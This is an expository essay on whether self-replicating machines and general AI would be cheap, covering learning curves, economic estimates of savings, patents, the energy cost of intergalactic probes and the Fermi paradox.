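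Nuclear power shows that a machine can be expensive even if it uses little matter. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Uranium fuel does cost only about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, but reactors are expensive to build. The two newest American ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Builders assemble these huge machines on site, in small numbers, under strict safety rules that often force design changes. South Korea built similar reactors one after another and reduced its costs, so the physics of fission doesn't make costs rise.

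The technologies that became cheap started at costs far above any physical minimum. Factories make transistors and solar cells as small, nearly identical units, so engineers can try an improvement and see the result within months. Each technology also found buyers while it was still expensive. For example, satellites used solar cells long before houses did. DNA sequencing got cheaper fastest between 2007 and 2009, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once and the cost of a genome fell from about $9 million to about $70,000.

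Raw materials behave differently. Way and colleagues note that fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better drilling and mining only make up for the loss of the easiest deposits. They say the same holds for all minerals. A new process can still cause a large one-off fall in price. Freitas gives the example of aluminium, which cost $16 a pound in 1884, before electric smelting, and 19 cents in 1914. The price of electricity then kept aluminium from getting much cheaper.

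General AI is like computing, since it runs on chips and the price of AI at a fixed level of ability has been falling several-fold a year. Much of the other machinery in a replicator is more like nuclear power or mining, because smelters and drills handle heavy material and engineers have already spent more than a century improving them.

It is harder to predict whether an assembler would become cheap. Today's atom-placing microscopes resemble antimatter production, with tiny amounts of product at an enormous unit cost. But cells show that the physical minimum for building with molecules is low, so an assembler could in principle become cheap, as transistors did. Practice alone probably wouldn't achieve this. At a dollar an hour and a carbon pair a minute, placing one atom costs about 0.8 cents. If each doubling of total output cut the cost by 20 per cent, reaching a dollar per kilogram would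 take 244 doublings. Starting from a few hundred atoms, engineers would have to place about 10⁷⁶, far more than the Milky Way contains. If each doubling cut the cost by 40 per cent, they would need to build only about a million tonnes. A forecast that depends so heavily on one guess is worth very little, and supporters of assemblers expect costs to fall because the machine would copy itself, rather than through practice.

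### Does self-replication change the comparison?

MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* says that a potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins, yet costs less than a dollar a pound, because it can make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* expects self-replication to bring most manufacturing costs down to the level of wood or wheat, or even lower. The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt reached a similar view when they looked for a way to turn carbon dioxide into chalky rock on a vast scale. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they calculated that buying the machinery would bankrupt anyone, and concluded that the machines would have to build each other.

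Self-replication would remove one large cost. Vogtle's owners had to pay thousands of workers and suppliers, while the owner of a fully closed replicator would pay only for what the next copy consumes. The price of a machine could then fall steeply even if nobody improved the design.

The inputs each copy needs might not fall at all. If cost depends on cumulative output, as in Wright's law, a replicator that doubled 40 times in 11 hours would cut its inputs per copy 7,500-fold. If cost depends on time, as in Moore's law, 11 hours would make no difference. Historical data can't distinguish between the two because output and time nearly always rose together. In McNerney's model, though, improvement comes from trying changes, and making identical copies involves no changes, so the 11 hours would more likely make no difference. Vitamins, the parts a replicator can't make itself, would also still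 add to the cost, and their price would depend on how fast some other industry improves.

Farming is the best historical test, since crops have copied themselves for farmers for about 10,000 years. Food is cheap but not free, because farmers still need land, water, fertiliser and transport. Freitas expects nanofactories to cut the price of durable goods about a hundredfold but that of food and other non-durables only about fivefold. One reason is that plant and animal cells already do most of the manufacturing in food. Freitas also lists interferon, a medicine grown in bacteria, at $190 million a kilogram. Purification, testing and patents can keep a product expensive even when the organism that makes it multiplies cheaply.

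### How much of the economy would get cheaper?

In a 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: No nanotech before AI*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how much people would save if factories were free. Hanson put manufacturing at about 17 per cent of the US economy and said physical capital, such as machines and buildings, earned about 20 per cent of income. Multiplying the two puts factory equipment's share of the economy at around 3.5 per cent. Making all of it free would be worth about one year of economic growth.

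Manufacturing equipment is also a small share of the cost of ordinary goods. *Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson, 2003) estimated that manufacturing makes up 15 per cent of the cost of most consumer goods, and equipment about a third of that. A pair of shoes that sells for $100 would cost about $95 if the factory's equipment were free. The $95 pays for things like design, materials, shipping, shops and advertising.

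John Clark replied that the first calculation left out most of what nanotechnology would do. He said people wouldn't need to ship goods they could make at home or repair things they could replace, and farming and construction would become kinds of manufacturing. Hanson answered that Clark's "Nanotechnology" was much better than his own "nanotech", which was only a factory that people would have to learn to use.

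Freitas's forecast is closer to Clark's view, since it cuts the whole retail price of goods. In 2005 Americans spent 12.8 per cent of their consumption budget on durable goods, 29 per cent on non-durables and 58.2 per cent on services. If durables became a hundred times cheaper and non-durables five times cheaper, while service prices stayed the same, a basket that cost $100 would cost $64. That saving equals about 13 years of growth at Hanson's rate, but services would make up $58 of the $64. The result is also fairly close to the limit Hanson (2000) gave in an earlier post, which was that people would still be paying for more than 70 per cent of what they buy if manufacturing and design were both free.

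General AI would lower costs much more than the assembler would. By Hanson's figures, about 70 per cent of income goes to people's labour and skills, 20 times the share that goes to factory equipment, and Hanson agreed that making labour cheap across all industries would be "a huge deal". Freitas thought that robots with AI could bring the price of services down as far as the price of durable goods, if people were willing to accept the robots. Hanson deliberately left powerful AI out of his early estimates because the first years of a nanotechnology economy seemed easier to predict.

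AI would also reduce the cost of design. Hanson had warned that design might become more expensive in a fully automated factory, because no workers would be there to fix problems on the line. An AI could fix those problems too. Suppose a product costs $10 million to design and only 1,000 people want it, so design adds $10,000 to the cost of each unit. If AI did the design for a tenth of the price, which is within the range estimated earlier for rewriting a large program, it would add $1,000. The cost of physical tests would fall less, since a company still has to crash a car or wait to see whether a drug harms anyone.

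Once general AI and universal assemblers exist, the remaining costs would include energy, raw materials, land and waste disposal. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* adds regulation and marketing.

Hanson also questioned whether a general-purpose machine would outcompete specialised ones. General-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors, although they were slower and used more energy, because mass production made them cheap and programming them was easier than designing a new device. The same may not hold for factories. *Toward deep automation* compares general-purpose robots with simple machines that each make a single motion. If a simple machine costs a hundredth as much and works ten times as fast, a chain of them does 1,000 times as much work for the same money. In *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, written for the Foresight Institute, Hall expected billion-dollar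 plants to be able to make desktop nanofactories long before the desktop machines could copy themselves. Hall thought desktop machines would be limited and relatively expensive for most of the time they were in use.

A home factory could still be a good buy if it spent most of its time idle, as home computers do. Making one more object would then cost little more than its feedstock and energy. If the factory ran all day, making a chair would mean not making something else. Someone who replied to Hanson in the *Social Implications of Nanotech* discussion thought that idle capacity was reasonable to expect and that today's factories were a poor guide. That may be right for a machine that costs $10 to make, but it is less convincing for the first models.

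### When every machine needs the same inputs

A machine that uses little energy can still make energy expensive if enough people own one. Suppose a billion households each run a three-kilowatt nanofactory around the clock. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each nanofactory would cost about $2,600 a year. Together the nanofactories would draw three terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the world uses now.

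The price increase depends on how easily suppliers can expand. If the quantity they offer is proportional to the price raised to the power ε, doubling the quantity multiplies the price by 2^(1/ε). The price would quadruple if ε were 0.5, a plausible value when power stations take years to build, but would rise by only 15 per cent if ε were 5.

Nagy and colleagues mention that the cost of solar panels rose for a time because of materials. The main cause was a shortage of purified silicon, whose price climbed from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Manufacturers then built more silicon plants, and the price collapsed. Electricity has become much cheaper relative to other goods over the long run. Freitas found that American households paid 10.5 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1907 and 9.9 cents in 2005, while prices in general rose 22-fold.

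Replicators could expand supply faster than any earlier industry by building mines and power plants, but they couldn't make more land. Freitas calculates that an acre of very cheap solar panels on vacant farmland would produce 4.4 million kilowatt-hours over ten years, at a total cost of $3,200. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would sell for $440,000. Landowners who had been asking $500 an acre would soon ask for far more, and Freitas expects higher land prices or tariffs to close much of the gap between cost and price. Cheaper electricity would eventually reduce what the land could earn, but the owners of good sites would keep part of the benefit. People might likewise use what they save on building houses to outbid each other for places to live.

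A factory on an asteroid wouldn't have this problem until its owners had competitors there. A shortage of rare elements could still limit it, because each copy would use up some of the local supply and later copies would have to process poorer rock.

### Patents, licences and a single owner

The price of a replicator also depends on who is allowed to make one. A seller without competitors earns the most by charging e/(e − 1) times the marginal cost, where e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If e is 1.5, the seller charges three times the cost, and if e is 1.1, 11 times. Even at 11 times the cost, a machine that costs $10 to make would sell for $110, which households could afford. Freitas's retail price of $4,400 is much higher because it also covers advertising, insurance, legal costs and customer support.

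Hanson (2000) expected sellers of nanotechnology goods to charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay, as airlines and drug companies try to do. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* suggests that sellers might offer "lifestyle packages" of designs in exchange for most of a person's income. It also warns that a company that owned the technical standards for home factories would have a commanding position in the economy, as Intel and Microsoft had with personal computers.

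*Corporate Cornucopia* (2006) considers what the first company with a nanofactory would do. High prices would encourage others to develop their own, so the company might keep the machine secret for years. It could sell diamonds and slightly better computers while borrowing money for research it no longer needed, to make the technology look difficult. Later it could sell cheap versions of its products that worked only in poor countries, using satellite positioning to switch them off elsewhere. The essay assumes the company is very disciplined and has a lead of a few years. It also predicts that other countries and criminals would ignore the patents.

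Self-replication makes such a monopoly unusually fragile, because a thief would need only one machine to make more. The owner's obvious defence is to sell machines that can't copy themselves, as Freitas expected. Another is to give the machine away and charge a subscription for the designs. Either way, customers would get cheap goods but not a replicator, and the owner would decide how many replicators existed.

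In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a product that copies itself: patented soybeans. A farmer had planted the soybeans and saved some of the harvest to plant again. The Court held that buying a patented seed gives the farmer the right to use or resell it, but not to grow new copies without the patent holder's permission. That control is temporary, since a patent usually lasts about 20 years. Monsanto's patent on its first herbicide-resistant soybeans expired in 2015, and American farmers can now legally save and replant some of those varieties.

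## What happens to the larger conclusions if the assumption is wrong?

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the energy needed to reach other galaxies twice, once with a 30-gram replicator and once with a 500-ton one. Comparing the results shows how much of their conclusion depends on the replicator being small and needing little energy.

### Thirty grams or 500 tons

Armstrong and Sandberg reached 30 grams by scaling up from a one-gram acorn, because the job on an asteroid is harder. Their lower limit was the Merkle-Freitas assembler, with ten times its mass to allow for something like a bacterium's membrane, but they knew of no way to engineer anything that small. Their upper limit was Freitas's 1980 probe, because its design rests on very cautious assumptions about nearly everything. Anyone who finds 30 grams absurd can check whether the argument still works with the probe's 500 tons.

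The two limits differ by a factor of about 10²², so they do little to support 30 grams in particular. In the 2018 talk, Armstrong called 500 tons "far too much" and said many people find 30 grams ridiculous, though it wasn't clear whether they meant ridiculously high or low.

The table shows how long the launches would take using the Sun's whole output, if collectors turned a third of the sunlight into usable energy and half of that energy reached the probes.

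| Way of braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Probe carrying 30 g | Number of probes | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

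Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to distant galaxies. The plan calls for 40 probes per galaxy at the highest speed and two at lower speeds, because at the highest speed a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit as hard as a grenade.

In every row, the heavy replicator takes about 16.7 million times as long as the light one, which is the ratio of their masses. With fusion rockets, each ton of replicator adds about 23 years. A 100-kilogram replicator would take 2.3 years, NASA's 100-ton lunar seed about 2,300 years, and a 44,000-ton machine, as heavy as a large battleship, about a million years. A probe travelling at 80 per cent of light speed would take longer than that to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

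A civilisation with heavy replicators could also wait for lighter ones. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) projected that the mass of a brain-equivalent AI payload would fall roughly tenfold between 2050 and 2060. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* extended the trend to about one kilogram by 2090, and noted that owners might keep postponing the launch as payloads got lighter. Going from 500 tons to 30 grams takes only 24 halvings. If the mass halved once a century, a civilisation could wait 630 years, spend another 145 launching, and finish more than 10,000 years earlier than if it had started with the heavy replicators.

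### When the rockets are worse than expected

Most of a probe's mass is fuel for stopping. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed w, the mass at the start of braking divided by the mass that arrives is

m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/w)·artanh(v/c)]

where v is the speed it has to lose and c is the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of 8.4 per cent of light speed. To stop from 80 per cent, it needs about 450,000 times the mass of the replicator, which is how 30 grams becomes roughly 15 tonnes.

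Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent, a slightly worse rocket needs far more fuel. In MIRI's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said it hardly matters whether launching the small replicators takes six hours or 15 years. But with 500-ton replicators and a fusion rocket that is 45 per cent less efficient, the launch would take a billion years.

The launch time depends on what "less efficient" means. By the paper's equation, the launch would take about 450 million years if the exhaust were 45 per cent slower. If the fuel instead released 45 per cent less energy, the exhaust would slow by only about a quarter, and the launch would take around a million years. A faster exhaust would shorten the launch. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) assumed an exhaust speed of 11.9 per cent of light speed for fusion, which would cut the original 11,400 years to about 230.

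With the slower exhaust, fuel would limit the launch far more than time would. The 1.52 billion heavy probes would together weigh about two and a half times as much as the Earth. Two-fifths of their fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and they would need dozens of times as much deuterium as Jupiter contains.

The simplest remedy is to go slower. This table applies the same equations to fusion rockets at two speeds:

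| Replicator | Launch time at 80% of light speed | Launch time at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 6 hours | 1 second |
| 500 tons | 11,400 years | 6 months |
| 500 tons, exhaust 45% slower | About 450 million years | About 110 years |

Intergalactic travel would still be possible with a heavy replicator and a poor rocket, but the slower probes could reach only 116 million galaxies instead of 762 million. The expansion of the universe would carry the others out of range.

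Another remedy is to brake without fuel. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. According to MIRI, Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin's results imply that a magnetic sail could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. Armstrong describes Drexler's idea of a probe that carries a gun and fires the payload backwards, so the payload doesn't have to carry its own fuel. Launching all the 500-ton replicators at 80 per cent of light speed would take eight days if each brake weighed nothing, and three months if it weighed ten times as much as its replicator.

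Sandberg later named the accelerator and the braking rockets as the weakest parts of the 2013 paper. The accelerator certainly needs more work, since an electromagnetic gun as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to push each probe with a force 40,000 times its weight on Earth to reach 80 per cent of light speed. Sandberg now prefers lasers for launching and a detachable laser for braking. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) suggests using the energy of pulsars, which are rapidly spinning dead stars. A young pulsar can release more than 10³¹ watts, some 26,000 times the Sun's output, but a civilisation would first have to get its probes there.

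The energy table leaves out the decay of tritium in the braking rocket's fuel. The rocket uses deuterium and tritium, but half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years, and the journey takes millions of years. Helium-3 could replace the tritium because it is stable and yields about as much energy, though it is harder to fuse.

Sandberg was less worried about taking planets apart or building at the destination, which seemed like ordinary extensions of automation, robotics and atomically precise manufacturing. This is reasonable as far as energy is concerned, since there would be enough for even a 44,000-ton replicator. But a replicator that can't make its own chips would end the expansion after the first landing, while a bad rocket would only delay or shorten it.

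### How cheap is cheap enough?

Three conclusions that people draw from cheap replicators need different degrees of cheapness:

| Conclusion | Who has to afford it | Replicator mass it can tolerate | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star-spanning civilisation could spread between galaxies | The owners of a star's output | Tens of thousands of tons | A million years |
| A small group could do it alone | A group with a small share of that output | Up to hundreds of tons, if no rival is faster | Decades in a race, otherwise centuries |
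| People on Earth would soon enjoy material abundance | Households | Almost any | A few years |

The conclusion that a civilisation could spread across the stars hardly depends on the cost assumption. If its factories used 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as Phoenix's nanofactory, building a 500-ton replicator would still take less than a ten-billionth of the energy that its probe carries at launch. The conclusion does require each machine to gather more than it consumes and to copy itself before it wears out.

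A civilisation planning a journey of millions of years could also tolerate long delays in capturing its star's output. In the plan to dismantle Mercury, lifting the planet's material into space takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and processing and losses take nine times as much. If all the energy for processing and losses became heat at the planet, and the surface could safely radiate at 1,500 kelvin, shedding that heat would take about 24,000 years, whereas the plan allows 31 years. Processing the material in orbit would shorten the delay, but even 24,000 years would matter little to such a civilisation.

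Small groups matter because they may want to colonize space when everyone else does not. Armstrong and Sandberg mention utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts, religious groups, and people trying to escape a dominant power. A group that controlled a millionth of the Sun's output could launch a fusion probe with a 30-gram replicator every 14 seconds, or one with a 500-ton replicator every seven and a half years. Either rate would be enough to start, because a single successful landing could give the group a new star.

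Rivals make this harder. *Space races* shows that a group with more resources can send the same probes to the same places faster, unless the weaker group surprises it. The weaker group could also settle nearby stars first and use their energy for a faster launch. In Sandberg's example, the stronger group needs 240 years to reach a target 200 light years away. The weaker group would need 361 years if it went directly, but only 214 if it gathered resources nearby first. This works only if it gathers for more than seven years and less than about 40, so a replicator that takes 500 years to copy itself would be too slow.

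A group with only Earth's resources would have to travel slowly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) considers a ten-kilogram probe at one per cent of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, worth $1.25 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The energy for a 500-ton replicator at that speed would cost $63 billion, which only a state could easily afford. At ten per cent, it would cost about $20 trillion, including the energy to launch the replicator's braking fuel. These prices leave out launcher losses, the seed and development. *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects* (2011) assumed a total cost of $1 trillion for a basic interstellar probe that doesn't copy itself.

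The group might recover its investment, if anyone could collect the returns. Reflective Disequilibrium calculates that the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface in a year carries about a million times the energy needed for a mission. At ten per cent of light speed, a probe that arrived within decades could recover the energy used to send it, at current discount rates. At one per cent or less, investors would need low discount rates or very fast construction at the destination.

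On Earth, a replicator's mass hardly matters, because the machine doesn't have to slow down from 80 per cent of light speed. A 500-ton replicator would weigh far less than a steelworks. Its cost per kilogram and the time it takes to make another matter more. An assembler that used 1,000 times the energy Phoenix estimated would need about $14,000 of electricity per kilogram, so it would be useful for making chips but not furniture. An AI that cost $120 an hour to run would be no cheaper than the engineer it replaced.

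Of the larger conclusions, abundance on Earth depends most on the assumption that general AI and universal assemblers would be cheap to run, but it doesn't need both technologies. Cheap AI labour and ordinary factories could make people much richer even if a 30-gram replicator were impossible.

### Could high cost explain why we see no aliens?

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the galaxy has had billions of years to produce them. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if they existed they would be here by now, and Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating machines. Cheap replicators would make the absence of aliens harder to explain, but if replicators are expensive, other civilisations may exist and have stayed at home.

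*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) notes that in 1994 Oliver raised energy as an objection to Hart and Tipler. The objection is strongest against ships that carry people. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) describes proposed "world ships" for thousands of settlers or more, with shielding equivalent to three feet of concrete.

Needing more resources would mostly delay machines, and the universe is old enough to allow for long delays. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at 80 per cent of light speed could have reached us from 38 million galaxies if they had left three billion years ago. If gathering resources for the launch had delayed them by a billion years, they could still have come from 9.6 million galaxies.

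Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reduces the argument to three numbers: how often a galaxy produces an expanding wave of machines, how fast the wave travels, and when the earliest waves could start. The waves need not consist of self-replicating probes. They could be anything that spreads and leaves a region unable to produce observers like us. For a given speed and starting time, the fraction of galaxies that the waves have filled by now is

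f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which waves start in each galaxy, and k combines the time available with the volume that a wave can cover. Kipping allows for the expansion of the universe, which slows the waves' progress.

With waves moving at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started one. This assumes that waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about the time the Earth took to produce a technological species. A more cautious start at 7.3 billion years, which also allows for the time before the oldest known rocky planets formed, raises the requirement to one galaxy in 240,000. With the earlier start and waves near light speed, one in a billion is enough. Only a tenfold increase in λ is needed to raise the filled fraction, f, from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

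Kipping's model has no term for cost, but cost could affect any of its three numbers. Expensive energy would make the waves slower. The volume they cover depends on the cube of their speed, so at one per cent of light speed, filling half the universe would take one wave per thousand galaxies. Slow building would matter less. At the density of galaxies Kipping assumes, a galaxy's nearest neighbour is typically about eight million light years away, so the journey would take more than 80 million years at a tenth of light speed. Spending another million years building each new launch site would slow the wave by about one per cent.

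The remaining possibility is that cost stops nearly every civilisation from starting. If every galaxy had produced one civilisation, and at least one in a million of those had launched a wave at a tenth of light speed, more than half the universe would now be full. An ordinary high price is unlikely to stop that many, because some civilisations would be richer or more patient than others. A machine that cost a planet's whole income for a century would take only a tiny fraction of the wealth of a civilisation that owned a star.

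Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) also objected that a one-way probe offers no return on investment. This may well be why most civilisations would never send one, but to explain why we see no probes, it would have to discourage every faction in every civilisation. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (Corbet, 2025) suggests that technology everywhere levels off not far above ours. Corbet concedes, however, that the launch cost may be modest when spread over a civilisation's lifetime, and relies instead on fear of what the probes might become and boredom with what they find. Corbet's rough guess of 100,000 civilisations in our galaxy makes it even harder to believe that none would be an exception.

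Our existence is weaker evidence against such waves than it seems, because we could only have appeared in a region that no wave had reached. Kipping considers a disputed rule that favours universes containing more observers like us. If civilisations and waves become more common together, the number of such observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when 63 per cent of galaxies are full. If waves were impossible, the same rule would favour a universe crowded with civilisations. Kipping thinks this conflicts with our failure to detect any, and so lends some support to the waves, but he accepts that other things could keep observers rare. The conflict isn't strong, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky.

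Ivliev accepts that expansion becomes cheap once a civilisation has automated industry in space, and concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever reached that stage. Ivliev expects any that do to spread using small probes that are hard to detect. If replicators are cheap, then an empty-looking galaxy would be stronger evidence that such civilisations are rare, though some might still escape notice.

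Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, accepts that a single successful replicator would be enough, but argues that probes face so many dangers that few would survive. Under Peacock's proposed law, the share that survives n dangers falls roughly as 0.6/n². Losses at that rate would not stop machines whose number keeps doubling. After 20 doublings and 20 dangers, about 1,600 of a million machines would remain, and their number would still be growing.

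A stronger version of the cost explanation comes from Peter Marinko, a metallurgist writing on Centauri Dreams, who thinks the galaxy may be quiet because replication is much harder than the usual calculations suggest. On Earth, separating ore relies on gravity and water, which asteroids lack. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to be made in another furnace. Nearly all electrical wire has plastic insulation, and the inorganic substitutes are brittle and heavy. The probe also has to survive a voyage of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and engineers have almost no experience with machines more than about 50 years old.

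Readers pointed out that some asteroids contain carbon compounds, and that a probe could spin to imitate gravity. These answers might solve particular problems, but Marinko mainly argues that a replicator must rebuild its whole industry faster than it decays. If each machine made only 0.9 working successors on average, one landing would lead to ten machines in total, including the original, before the line died out. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could still deliver probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies, but the probes would not fill any of them.

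A limit of this kind could explain the silence if it applied to every technology any species might invent. Living cells show that it can't apply to all replication, but it might apply to machines that have to start from bare rock and build a launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that people who favour such an explanation should look for the limits by exploratory engineering. Marinko similarly asks for a complete process for turning asteroid rock into finished iron parts, with every chemical accounted for and nothing supplied from Earth.
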